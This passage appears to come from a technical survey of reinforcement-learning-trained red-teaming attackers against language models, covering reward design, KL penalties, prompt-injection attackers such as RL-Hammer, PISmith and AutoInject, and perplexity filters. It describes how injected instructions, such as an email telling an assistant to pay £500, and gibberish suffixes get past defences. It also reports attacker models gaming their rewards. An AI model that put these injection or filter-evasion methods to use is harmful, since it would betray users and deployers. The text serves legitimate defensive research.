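An exact copy gets a similarity score of 0.92, while a rewording with a cosine similarity of 0.85 gets 0.73. Suppose the copy succeeds 2% of the time and the rewording 15% of the time. If the developer adds the similarity score to the success rate, the copy gets 0.94 and the rewording 0.88. If the developer multiplies them, as Beutel and colleagues do, the copy gets 0.02 and the rewording 0.11.

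### Judges that score relevance

A language model can judge relevance more flexibly than an embedding can. It may check the prompt, the target's response or the whole conversation, and it can detect different kinds of drift from each.

*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a consistency classifier that compares the attacker's prompt with the assigned request and returns 1 if the two have the same purpose and 0 otherwise. The classifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 7,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4. GPT-4 was instructed to label a pair as consistent only if the main nouns and actions of the request, or synonyms for them, appeared in what the prompt was trying to obtain. Background details could change.

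The classifier is used during a warm-up stage, before the attacker receives any reward for making a target fail. The reward in that stage is

R = consistency + diversity

A prompt's diversity score is its rank, from 0 to 1, among the consistent prompts written for the same request. An inconsistent prompt gets 0 for both consistency and diversity, so the attacker gets no reward for making a prompt different by changing the subject. In the next stage, a judge reads the request, the prompt and the response. The prompt gets 1 plus its diversity score if the judge decides the attack succeeded, and 0 otherwise. This stage has no separate consistency reward, but only consistent prompts get the diversity bonus.

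A prompt could fairly easily satisfy the rule about nouns and actions without preserving the request. "Explain why nobody should promise a full refund for a ten-minute delay" contains all the important words of the railway request but asks for something else. The rule could also reject an indirect prompt that would have made the assistant promise the refund. Guo and colleagues remove the consistency term only along with the rest of the warm-up stage, which makes the final attacks slightly less diverse. With all stages included, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time on average across eight targets, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

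*CHASE* (2026) also uses a separate judge for rewritten prompts, but its score for how well a prompt keeps the original intent can be any value from 0 to 1. A nearly faithful prompt can therefore score higher than an off-topic one, even when a binary classifier would reject both.

In a multi-turn conversation, checking each prompt against the original request can be too strict. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, describe intent drift as a gradual move from the original harmful request to harmless, irrelevant or incoherent topics. Their example starts as a request for help with hacking and ends as a discussion of the ethics of hacking. They note that a small detour can lower a target's defences, so their reward depends only on the final response. The attacker also writes all its turns in advance so that the target's early replies can't pull it off topic, but this means it can't react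 to anything the target says.

The judge in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026) reads the entire conversation, scores how far each turn advances the goal, and raises a separate flag if the conversation has completely lost its connection to the goal. Partial drift would not raise the flag, so catching it depends on the turn scores.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use one reward to measure whether the target's response fulfils the objective and another to measure whether the attacker's prompt is faithful to it. They unexpectedly found that the attacker could look faithful by answering the harmful objective itself instead of writing a prompt that would make the target answer it. They therefore set the prompt reward to zero if the output contained signs of an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists.

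Their attackers stayed on the objective but still became repetitive. After training, one attacker almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. This framing can score well for faithfulness, fluency and success at once, and the reward did not favour any other. Relevance terms control the subject of an attack but do not stop the attacker from using the same trick on every subject. An entropy bonus produced some other settings, such as documentaries and training courses, but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%.

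### Adding or multiplying the scores

A relevance score has to be combined with the success score, and the method of combining them can change which of two prompts ranks higher. For example, one method may rank a prompt that always succeeds but is barely relevant above one that succeeds less often but stays closer to the goal, while another method may reverse that order.

| Prompt | Success | Relevance | Sum | Product |
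|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly off topic | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Mostly on topic | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.24 |

Adding the two scores favours the off-topic prompt because it leads by 0.6 in success and trails by only 0.5 in relevance. Multiplying them instead caps the reward at the relevance score, so a prompt with a relevance of 0.1 can never earn more than 0.1, however well it works.

Multiplying the success and relevance scores can also block learning. Most prompts fail early in training, so they earn no reward however relevant they are. Adding the scores would still reward the more relevant prompts and teach the attacker to follow its instructions. A training schedule can combine some of the advantages of both methods. *Jailbreak-R1* does this by teaching consistency before it introduces the success reward.

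Feng and colleagues multiply relevance by a sum of other qualities:

R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

All three scores describe the target's final response and lie between 0 and 1. A response can make up for low risk with more detail, but neither can make up for a response to the wrong request. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same form for the response, and a similar one for the prompt:

P = f × (c + h) / 200

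Here f is faithfulness to the objective, c is compliance with the assigned strategy and h is coherence and fluency, each scored from 0 to 10. A prompt with an f of 1 gets only 0.1 even if c and h are both 10, while a prompt with an f of 10 gets 0.5 if c and h are both 5. The method then normalises the prompt and response rewards separately before adding them, so a poor prompt reward doesn't cancel a good response reward. The ablation changes other parts of training but never removes the faithfulness factor, so that factor's contribution is unknown.

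Multiplying the success reward by the relevance score gives the relevance judge's mistakes a larger effect. If the judge wrongly gives a good attack a relevance of 0, the attack receives no reward, whereas with addition it would keep its reward for success. A developer can reduce this problem by setting a minimum relevance score above zero, but this also raises the reward for some irrelevant prompts.

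### OpenAI's method: many goals, each with its own reward

Beutel and colleagues split red-teaming into choosing goals and finding attacks that achieve them. They prompt a language model for the goals, because prompting easily produces a wide range of goals but few successful attacks. They use reinforcement learning for the attacks, because it finds successful ones, although it tends towards mode collapse.

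Each generated goal has two parts, an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the judge. For a harmless goal, the instruction might be to persuade the user to exercise daily, and the criterion might be that the response "urges daily exercise". A language model writes hundreds of these pairs from a few examples. It can also convert an existing collection of unsafe requests into pairs. The prompt for this conversion requires each criterion to be specific, because a criterion that named only crime in general would let the attacker switch to any crime the target will discuss.

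The rule-based reward is the probability that a language model answers "yes" when asked whether the text meets the criterion, for instance whether it urges daily exercise. The attacker's prompt contains the instruction and an example attack, and the similarity score uses the same example as its reference.

One goal can have many successful attacks, so training continues for five attempts per goal. After each attempt, the attacker learns whether it succeeded and receives a request for a new and different attack on the same goal. From the second attempt on, it earns a diversity reward based on its similarity to the closest earlier attempt:

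D = 1 − max cosine similarity to an earlier attempt

A diversity reward based on plain similarity would encourage the attacker to change the topic, because a new topic makes two texts look very different. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the topic from the embeddings first. They find the space spanned by the embeddings of all the example attacks in the batch, then subtract the part of each new attack's embedding that lies in that space. The remainder is meant to represent style.

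Suppose each embedding has length 1, with a component of 0.9 along a topic direction and 0.44 along a style direction, and that the directions for different topics and styles are all perpendicular.

| Change from the earlier attempt | D with full embeddings | D with style only |
|---|---|---|
| New topic, same style | 0.81 | 0 |
| Same topic, new style | 0.19 | 1 |

When the reward uses the full embeddings, the attacker gains most by leaving the topic, and removing the topic would ideally let it gain only by changing the style. In real embeddings, topic and style overlap. The example attacks have a style of their own, so removing their directions also removes some of the style that the reward is supposed to measure.

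The complete reward is

R = success × similarity to the example × D × length factor

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and D only to later ones. The length factor falls from 1 to 0.5 as prompts get longer. This discourages the attacker from adding arbitrary text to make its prompts look different, and it favors short attacks, which real people are more likely to come across. The lower limit of 0.5 keeps length from cancelling the other terms, since rewards near zero hurt training.

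### Success on the assigned goal

Beutel and colleagues tested the method against GPT-4 Turbo, using attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5. They trained each version three times and gave it ten attempts per goal in testing.

One experiment used indirect prompt injection, in which text from a web page or another tool contains instructions that the user never gave. These instructions are meant to be irrelevant to the user's request, so an attack can fully achieve its goal without fitting the surrounding text. The attackers were trained on 4,664 goals with instructions placed in web pages and tested on 1,102 new goals with instructions in the output of other tools. The only measure of success was the rule-based reward for the assigned goal.

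| Method | Success | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with an example, no training | 2% | 0.78 |
| Rule-based reward and similarity, single attempt | 32% | 0.56 |
| Several attempts, full embeddings | 42% | 0.50 |
| Several attempts, style only | 35% | 0.62 |

Training made the attackers far more successful while keeping them on the assigned goals. The advantage of the style-only reward is less certain. It produced higher style diversity than the version with full embeddings, but the figure for full embeddings has a reported error of 0.14. In the printed examples, the attacker trained on single attempts stays close to the example it was given and hardly changes its wording between attempts.

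The other experiment was on eliciting unsafe content, with 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing. Its success term averaged the rule-based reward and the score from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects unsafe content of any kind. The next table shows success on each measure separately.

| Method | Unsafe by moderation score | Assigned goal achieved | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
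| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 1% | 0.21 |
| Rule-based reward and similarity, single attempt | 89% | 15% | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, full embeddings | 86% | 3% | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, style only | 79% | 3% | 0.48 |

Most attacks by the trained attackers were unrelated to the assigned goal, or at least didn't achieve it, even though all the attackers look successful by the moderation score. Beutel and colleagues explain that their attackers mainly learned to satisfy the moderation classifier and largely ignored the rule-based reward.

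The success term makes this possible because it averages the moderation and goal scores. An attack with a moderation score of 0.9 and a goal score of 0 earns 0.45, while one with scores of 0.3 and 0.5 earns only 0.40. Multiplying the two scores would give 0 and 0.15 instead. The method multiplies its main terms to stop the attacker from neglecting any of them, but the average within the success term still lets it neglect the goal. Beutel and colleagues mention multiplying the two scores as an alternative but don't test it in this paper.

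The versions trained for several attempts did worse on the assigned goals, perhaps because the similarity term tied only their first attempt to the example. A separate comparison, with one run per version, suggests that the similarity term mattered more than the rule-based reward. Adding it clearly increased diversity, while the rule-based reward without it gave results close to those of plain reinforcement learning.

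### What a strict relevance term excludes

A relevance term lowers the reward for every failure outside the assigned goal. Suppose the attacker testing refund rules finds a prompt that makes the railway assistant reveal another passenger's phone number. If the reward is success multiplied by relevance, the prompt gets almost no reward and training makes it rarer, although the developer would probably care more about the phone number than about refunds. Generating many goals reduces this risk but can't remove it, because the attacker gets no reward for failures that none of the goals cover.

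Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about strict relevance checks in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*. The team, at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, trains attackers against the safeguards of financial-services assistants. They looked for cases where their judge, Opus 4.8, credited an attack even though the judge's own explanation pointed to a different kind of misbehaviour. One of the researchers reviewed 274 such cases and confirmed that none had achieved the assigned goal.

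Withholding the reward in these cases keeps training on topic. But some of the 274 responses may have been real failures of another kind, and the paper doesn't count them. The cases were also selected because they looked doubtful, so they don't show how often the judge makes this mistake.

A specialised decision model called Jev rejected 223 of the 274, or 81%. On a larger collection of recorded exchanges, Opus accepted 98.9% of the attacks that Jev accepted as successful, but Jev accepted only 66.5% of those that Opus did. Opus may have wrongly accepted some of the remaining third, but any valid attacks among them would have earned no reward from Jev at its fixed threshold.

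Liu and colleagues measured the downside of strictness more directly in a task where each attack had to contain a particular piece of personal data in some recognisable form. They used 800 checks of attacker-written prompts to compare several ways of verifying that the data was present.

| Verifier | Valid attacks rejected | Invalid attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model judge | 11.0% | 13.5% |
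| Text recognition and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Compared with the earlier judge, text recognition and matching accepted far fewer invalid attacks but rejected nearly one valid attack in five. The valid attacks it rejected are likely those with unusual disguises, which a developer would especially want to find. Opus and Jev made fewer errors of both kinds, so a better verifier can avoid much of this trade-off when the requirement is as definite as including one piece of data.

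These error rates concern attacks on the assigned goal. No 2026 study appears to have measured how many unlisted failures a relevance term excludes. Researchers could test this directly by training two attackers that differ only in that term, then having people sort all the failures each one finds.

Until then, a developer can withhold the reward for an off-goal failure and still save it for review. Broader goals also help. Liu and colleagues give each goal a level of specificity and make less specific goals available as the attacker succeeds. A goal such as "Make the assistant break a company rule" would cover both the invented refund and the leaked phone number, but would also give the attacker more room to repeat whichever violation is easiest.

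## Attackers trained without the KL penalty

Some developers leave out the KL penalty because, they argue, penalising an attacker for straying from ordinary text also keeps it away from attacks that work. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) favour the entropy part of the KL, which encourages varied prompts and so makes a rare success more likely. They object to the cross-entropy part because it pulls the attacker towards a general-purpose model not specialised in effective attacks. Staying near the reference model is a safeguard when training a chatbot, since that model already behaves acceptably, but Yin and colleagues think an attacker has to move far from its starting point to be useful.

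The formula for the ideal attacker shows how much the penalty can cost. Suppose a successful prompt earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and a fraction p₀ of the reference model's prompts succeed. The ideal attacker's success rate p* then satisfies

p* / (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

A KL coefficient β that suits a weak target can make a better-defended one look safe. With β at 0.1, if one reference prompt in ten succeeds, the ideal attacker succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. If only one in a million succeeds, the same β limits the ideal attacker to a success rate of about 2%, and halving β raises that limit to 99.8%.

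The penalty doesn't make the first success any rarer. The attacker starts as a copy of the reference model, so its KL is zero and nothing pulls it back yet. The trouble starts once it has moved, and a common training algorithm makes this worse. In group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, the attacker writes several prompts for the same goal, and each prompt gets an advantage:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

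Prompts with a positive advantage become more probable. If every prompt in the group fails, all the advantages are zero, and only the KL penalty changes the weights. For an attacker that succeeds 1% of the time and writes prompts in groups of eight, all eight fail in 92% of groups. Each time, the KL penalty moves the attacker back towards the reference model, and it loses some of what it learned from its few successes.

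### Prompt injection

Most attackers of this kind carry out indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in material the target reads. Suppose the railway's help assistant can issue refunds and reads passengers' emails. An email might contain an instruction to pay £500 into a certain account. The attack succeeds if the assistant makes the payment.

Successes are rare because developers train models to ignore planted instructions. But successes are easy to verify, because a program can check whether the assistant used the right tool with the right account number. A jumbled prompt therefore can't earn reward by confusing a classifier. This removes one of the main reasons attackers drift into gibberish, and makes dropping the KL penalty less risky than in an experiment on toxicity.

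### RL-Hammer

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained an attacker, RL-Hammer, with no KL penalty. RL-Hammer is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model with LoRA adapters. They trained it on 310 goals from InjecAgent, a collection of injection tests for models that use tools, and kept 100 others for the final test. The attacker wrote eight prompts per goal in each of 40 passes through the training goals, about 99,000 prompts in all.

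Ordinary GRPO reached about 60% success against an undefended Llama model but almost none against Meta-SecAlign, a Llama model of the same size that was fine-tuned to follow the user and ignore instructions found elsewhere.

Wen and colleagues compared several values of β and found that higher values always led to lower rewards. Even at 0.01, the attacker's final reward was well below what it reached at zero. The formula above can't explain this, because at 0.01 the predicted ideal success rate is near 100% unless the reference model succeeds less than once in 10⁴⁰ prompts. Zero advantages are a more likely explanation. An attacker that succeeds 98% of the time gets eight successes out of eight in 85% of its groups, so late in training, too, the penalty is often the only term affecting the update. The comparison measured reward but not readability, so it doesn't show whether the penalty kept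 prompts more readable.

The team trained the attacker on an easy target and a well-defended one at the same time so that it would succeed more often. A prompt earned full reward if it worked on both and partial reward if it worked on one. Training on the defended target alone kept the reward near zero throughout. Starting with the easy target and switching later produced attacks that didn't carry over to the defended one. Rewarding only prompts that worked on both targets slowed training and produced much weaker attacks.

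The attacker also had to put its prompt between two markers, and a successful attack earned nothing without them. When Wen and colleagues removed this rule, the attacker wrote very long prompts that repeated the goal dozens of times, and sometimes gibberish. The rule probably helps because endless text never reaches the closing marker. When the attacker got a small separate reward for correct formatting, it learned to earn that reward and neglected the attack.

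The table gives success rates on the 100 test goals.

| Target | Plain planted instruction | Attacker trained on the easy target only | Attacker also trained on this target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign 8B | 0% | 43% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 0% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 13% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 72% |

Wen and colleagues write that RL-Hammer reached a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but their figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are lower. The attacker for GPT-5 trained on both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. An attacker that trained on GPT-5-mini without GPT-5 succeeded 92% of the time on GPT-5-mini but never on GPT-5.

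InjecAgent is an easy setting for an attacker because the target has only two tools to choose from. On AgentDojo, a more realistic test with many tools, RL-Hammer succeeded 51% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are closer to the maximum than they look, because the two models completed only 63% and 40% of the same tasks when the user openly asked for them.

### RL-Hammer against a defence from October 2026

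*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the RL-Hammer recipe to test a new defence. A language model's attention heads control how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. The defence adds a small set of learned weights that let each head reduce the influence of untrusted text. The team trained several attackers, each against a different target, and tried all of them on every model. The table shows the highest success rate any attacker reached.

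| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The best attacker against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, reached 36%.

Some of the difference may come from failed training. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attacker trained against the new defence succeeded only 3% of the time, while one trained against SecAlign succeeded 10% of the time against the same defended model. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the first attacker had too few successes to learn from, since only 3.2% of its attacks worked during training. Removing the KL penalty doesn't solve that problem, and an attacker that learns better from rare successes might find more. A separate attack that uses the model's weights reached 50% success against the defence, though it needed about three times as much computation as against the undefended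 model.

### PISmith: an entropy bonus with a cap

Yin and colleagues designed their own attacker, PISmith, for targets that almost never fail. It is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its training loss drops the cross-entropy part of the KL but keeps an entropy bonus:

loss = GRPO loss − b · H(π) if H(π) is below 0.5
loss = GRPO loss otherwise

The weight b is 0.01 when every attack fails and falls steadily to 0.001 when half of them succeed.

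Without the cap, the bonus would dominate early training. When nearly every prompt fails, the rewards give little direction, but the attacker can still raise its entropy by choosing tokens more randomly. According to Yin and colleagues, the prompts then become incoherent and no longer lead the target to do the planted task. If the cap of 0.5 is in nats per token, it corresponds to a choice between fewer than two equally likely tokens. The bonus therefore keeps the attacker from settling on a single prompt but does not push it towards random text. Hong and colleagues did not cap their entropy bonus and needed a separate penalty for gibberish.

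PISmith also gives extra weight to rare successes. If one prompt in a group of 15 succeeds, its advantage is 3.7 and each failure's is about −0.27, so the 14 failures together count as much as the success. PISmith multiplies the success's advantage by about 4.5. This factor falls to 1 once half the group succeeds.

The team trained PISmith on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on 13 sets of tasks, with Meta-SecAlign 8B as the target. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded, averaged over the 13 sets.

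| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty | 5% |
| PISmith without the entropy bonus | 9% |
| PISmith without extra weight on successes | 57% |
| Complete PISmith | 87% |

These results support the entropy bonus much more clearly than dropping the cross-entropy term. The version without the bonus presumably has no KL penalty either, yet it does hardly better than ordinary GRPO. No version combines a KL penalty with both of PISmith's additions, so it remains unknown how much, if at all, the cross-entropy term weakens the attacker.

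Success was less sensitive to the cap, at 75% with a cap of 0.2 and 78% with a cap of 1.0. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop at 1.0 to less coherent prompts, but they measured only success, not coherence, and didn't test the method without a cap. The extra weight on successes needed more careful tuning. Doubling its maximum from 5 to 10 cut the success rate to 20%, which they attribute to overfitting to a few lucky prompts.

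Most of the prompts they print are grammatical paragraphs claiming, often several times, that some rule has changed. One prompt aimed at Meta-SecAlign puts an instruction about traffic lights inside an absurd story about memes, goats and feral drones. It is fairly fluent but completely unrealistic, because no real email would contain it. Nothing in PISmith's reward discourages such prompts, although one example can't show how common they are.

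### AutoInject: strange strings despite a KL penalty

Attackers trained with a KL penalty can also produce very strange text. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) kept the penalty for its attacker, AutoInject, with a coefficient of 1.0 for most targets and 0.1 for two small ones. Some of the text AutoInject learned to write is still a string of unrelated words and stray punctuation, with repeated misspellings of "hallelujah".

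AutoInject's attacker is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes only a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which follows a fixed, readable message containing the planted instruction. Training restarts for each pair of a user's task and a planted task, and allows at most 260 trials on the target. Because nearly all early trials fail, another language model compares each new suffix with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective. This estimate is part of the reward, so the attacker can learn even when both suffixes fail.

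The strange text probably came from the attacker's instructions, which included example suffixes that Chen and colleagues had generated with Claude. They describe these examples as nonsensical sequences with special characters and repeated patterns, and suggest that the hallelujah strings may come from them. The model that compares suffixes also had instructions to focus on effectiveness instead of text quality, and to prefer more sophisticated patterns such as obfuscation.

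The KL penalty could do little about this because, as in *Atoxia*, the reference model reads the same instructions as the attacker. After several nonsense examples, more nonsense is a fairly likely continuation. Suppose the reference model gives a suffix a log-probability of −150 nats without the examples and −60 with them. If the attacker gives it −55, the log-ratio in the penalty is only 5 nats, whereas it would be 95 if the reference model had not read the examples.

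Some of these strings work on many tasks. One succeeded on 70 of AgentDojo's 949 task pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 with GPT-4o-mini and 2 with GPT-5-nano. It is unclear how much the string contributed, because Chen and colleagues give two descriptions of the fixed message it followed. In the main text they call it AgentDojo's direct instruction, which by itself succeeded on about 5 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the appendix they print a longer message signed in the user's name, a type that by itself succeeded on about 224. Adding the string greatly increased the number of successes if the fixed message was the first one, but reduced it if it was the second.

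The full method, which trains a new suffix for each pair, reached 58% success on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 24% for the best fixed message. Much of AutoInject's success comes from trying many suffixes and keeping the best. In tests on banking tasks against GPT-4.1-nano, an attacker whose weights never changed succeeded on 88% of pairs, while the trained one succeeded on 98%. Training mattered more against GPT-5-nano, where it raised success from 19% to 37%.

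### What keeps the language intact

RL-Hammer's prompts stayed readable, and fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter, even though nothing in its training measured fluency. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the pretrained weights.

Pretrained weights seem to keep language fluent only as long as the reward doesn't favour strange text. In the team's other experiments, the same starting weights led to endless repetition when the format rule was missing. When the team added a reward for prompts that shared few word sequences with one another, the attacker wrote run-on sentences with erratic capital letters, and its attacks still succeeded every time. A reward for differences in meaning had a milder effect, as the attacker put a random, irrelevant question in front of its usual prompt.

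LoRA may also help keep the prompts readable. Every RL-Hammer run used it, and Wen and colleagues didn't train all the weights for comparison, so its effect is unknown.

The attacker's instructions affect fluency more than is usually recognized. RL-Hammer's attacker was told to rewrite each goal as a clear, realistic prompt without changing its content, and the instructions suggested adding something before and after it. The trained attacker often followed this suggestion, copying the goal word for word and adding a polite or commanding sentence on either side. Much of the resulting prompt was fluent because the goal was already fluent. In AutoInject, the instructions had the opposite effect.

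A prompt also can't be completely garbled if the target has to carry out an instruction in it. To pay £500 into a certain account, the railway assistant must be able to get the amount and the account number from the email. But only that part of the text has to be understandable. RL-Hammer writes the whole planted text, so it has to express the goal somewhere. AutoInject only writes a suffix to a fixed message that already states the goal, so the suffix can be nonsense.

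### Is the KL penalty necessary?

Zheng and colleagues called the KL penalty necessary, while Wen and colleagues got their best results without it. The next table compares the conditions behind these results and includes the other two attackers.

| Work | Attacker | KL coefficient | Check on success | Language of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-2 | 0.001 | toxicity classifier | held in check by a gibberish term |
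| Wen and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0 | program that checks the action | readable, often one pattern |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 0 | language-model judge or a check on the action | mostly grammatical, sometimes absurd |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 1.0 or 0.1 | program that checks the action | some strings of unrelated words |

The first two results conflict less than they seem to. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, LoRA made most of the difference, and RL-Hammer uses LoRA. Zheng and colleagues also used a KL coefficient one tenth of the smallest positive value that Wen and colleagues mention. GPT-2 is much weaker than an 8-billion-parameter chat model and can't follow detailed instructions about what to write. It was also trained against a fallible toxicity classifier. An attacker with these limitations has more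 need of a KL penalty.

Dropping the penalty may still have made prompts less varied, the problem Perez and colleagues used it to avoid. RL-Hammer tends to settle on a single pattern and apply it to every goal. A language model compared pairs of its prompts and classified 96% of the pairs as using the same strategy. Different training runs settled on different patterns, so a developer can get some variety by training several attackers. An entropy bonus like PISmith's might also help, but Yin and colleagues report PISmith's success rate, not how varied its attacks are.

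Removing the KL penalty may be safe because success is checked exactly, and there is less evidence about attackers that rely on a learned judge. Wen and colleagues also applied their method to ordinary requests for harmful content, with a classifier as the judge, and reached 99% success against GPT-4o and 97% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report no human check of those results. Yin and colleagues had two people label 200 of their language-model judge's cases. The labellers agreed with the judge on 196, and in the other four it had accepted a partial or ambiguous success. However, this judge made easier decisions, such as whether the target had displayed a fake error message instead of doing its task.

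## Perplexity filters and which attacks they stop

AutoInject's strings of unrelated words got several models to carry out planted instructions, but such text is easy to recognise. A perplexity filter blocks any input to which a language model assigns too low a probability. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer attackers that write fluently, because a fluent attack can still work after a company turns on a filter. How strong that reason is depends on what filters catch and how many ordinary users they block by mistake.

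### How a filter works

Before the target answers, a scoring model computes the perplexity of the whole input or of short windows of, say, ten tokens. The filter blocks the input if the perplexity of the whole, or of any window, exceeds a threshold.

The target model can score the prompt itself, since it already computes the token probabilities when processing it. Scoring with a separate model requires an extra pass over the text.

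The table shows how a filter's result depends on whether it computes perplexity over the whole prompt or over windows. In these invented prompts, each ordinary token has a log-probability of −3 nats, each junk token −9 and each serial-number token −8.

| Prompt | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest perplexity of a ten-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary tokens | 20 | 20 |
| 80 ordinary tokens, then 20 junk tokens | 67 | 8,100 |
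| 20 ordinary tokens, then 20 junk tokens | 400 | 8,100 |
| 80 ordinary tokens, then a ten-token serial number | 35 | 3,000 |

At a threshold of 1,000, a whole-prompt filter passes all four messages, because the ordinary text lowers the overall perplexity. A windowed filter blocks both attacks, but also blocks the message from the customer who quoted a serial number.

Larger windows bring back some of the dilution. For example, a 20-token window with ten ordinary tokens and ten junk tokens has a perplexity of only 400. One-token windows avoid this but also flag rare surnames.

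Filtering by window also puts long prompts at a disadvantage, because a single improbable window blocks the whole text. If one ordinary window in a thousand exceeds the threshold, a 50-token question has a 0.5% chance of being blocked by mistake, while a 2,000-token document has an 18% chance.

A developer can set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of ordinary prompts, or at a level that only 1% of them exceed. A developer who also has examples of attacks can choose the threshold that best separates them from the ordinary prompts, though it may suit only those attacks.

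### The first results, in 2023

Early work on perplexity filters responded to GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that uses a model's gradients to find a suffix of tokens to add to a harmful request. These suffixes look like random fragments of words, code and punctuation. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) scored prompts with such suffixes using GPT-2 and found that nearly nine in ten had a perplexity above 1,000. It also scored a wide range of ordinary prompts and concluded that false positives were a serious problem for a filter that used only a perplexity threshold.

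They then trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. The classifier removed most of the false positives and still detected most of the attacks in the test set. Length probably helps because short ordinary prompts often have high perplexity, since there is little context for predicting their first words. The classifier may also have learned the typical length of those attacks, in which case it would do worse on attacks of other lengths.

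In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set their filters' threshold at the highest perplexity in a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Filters that checked the whole prompt and filters that checked windows of it both detected all the GCG attacks. They also flagged about one in ten ordinary requests from a different collection, which the researchers considered far too many for a real service. When the researchers made GCG search for low perplexity as well, it struggled to keep perplexity low and still break the model.

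### Why a small false-positive rate is still a problem

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary prompts, so even a much lower false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million ordinary prompts and 100 attacks, of which 20 are gibberish and 80 are fluent. Its filter catches all the gibberish, none of the fluent attacks and 1% of the ordinary prompts:

false alarms = 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

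share of flags that are real = 20 / (20 + 10,000) = 0.2%

The filter blocks 500 innocent prompts for every attack it stops, and it misses four attacks in five. For half the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 20 in a million. A test on 1,000 ordinary prompts is too small to confirm a rate that low, because even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3,000 in a million (0.3%).

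Some users also face more false alarms than others. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) give multilingual questions, technical documentation and long instructions as examples of harmless text that can score high. They recommend that developers check false-positive rates separately for each language and field.

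A filter's overall rate of blocking ordinary prompts can hide large differences between users. Suppose 95% of a service's ordinary prompts are in English and the filter blocks 0.2% of those. If it blocks 1% of ordinary prompts overall, it must block about 16% of those in other languages. A programmer who pastes in an error log and a passenger who sends a railway's help assistant a badly misspelt complaint run a similar risk of being blocked.

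### Filters against fluent attacks

Attacks have become more fluent since 2023, partly because researchers wanted to get past these filters. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) compared GCG with three attacks that produce readable text. AutoDAN and their own method, RefDiv, start from readable prompts and repeatedly recombine sentences and replace words. AutoDAN-Turbo uses language models to write prompts and build a library of strategies. None of the three trains an attacker by reinforcement learning.

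The team pooled the final prompts from all four attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, including the failures, and measured their perplexity with a separate Qwen model. They then removed the 10% or 20% with the highest perplexity.

| Attack | Left after the 10% cut | Successful | Left after the 20% cut | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 424 | 140 | 213 | 61 |
| AutoDAN | 1,040 | 420 | 1,038 | 419 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 1,040 | 413 | 1,038 | 413 |
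| RefDiv | 1,040 | 444 | 1,039 | 444 |

The figures for the 20% cut are consistent with a pool of 4,160 prompts, 1,040 from each attack. That cut removed 827 GCG prompts and only five of the other 3,120. The figures for the 10% cut leave 200 fewer prompts than they should. The 424 GCG prompts reported as remaining may be a misprint for 624, or the cut may have been larger than stated. In either case, it removed no fluent prompts.

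The filter separated GCG from the fluent attacks well, but about a fifth of GCG's prompts survived the larger cut, and 61 of those worked. The pool contained no ordinary prompts, so the experiment can't measure a false-positive rate. A real filter would use a fixed threshold instead of removing a fixed share of incoming attacks. Nahin and colleagues point out that RefDiv had the highest success rate after filtering, at 42.7%, but this mainly reflects its success rate before filtering, since the filter removed almost none of its prompts.

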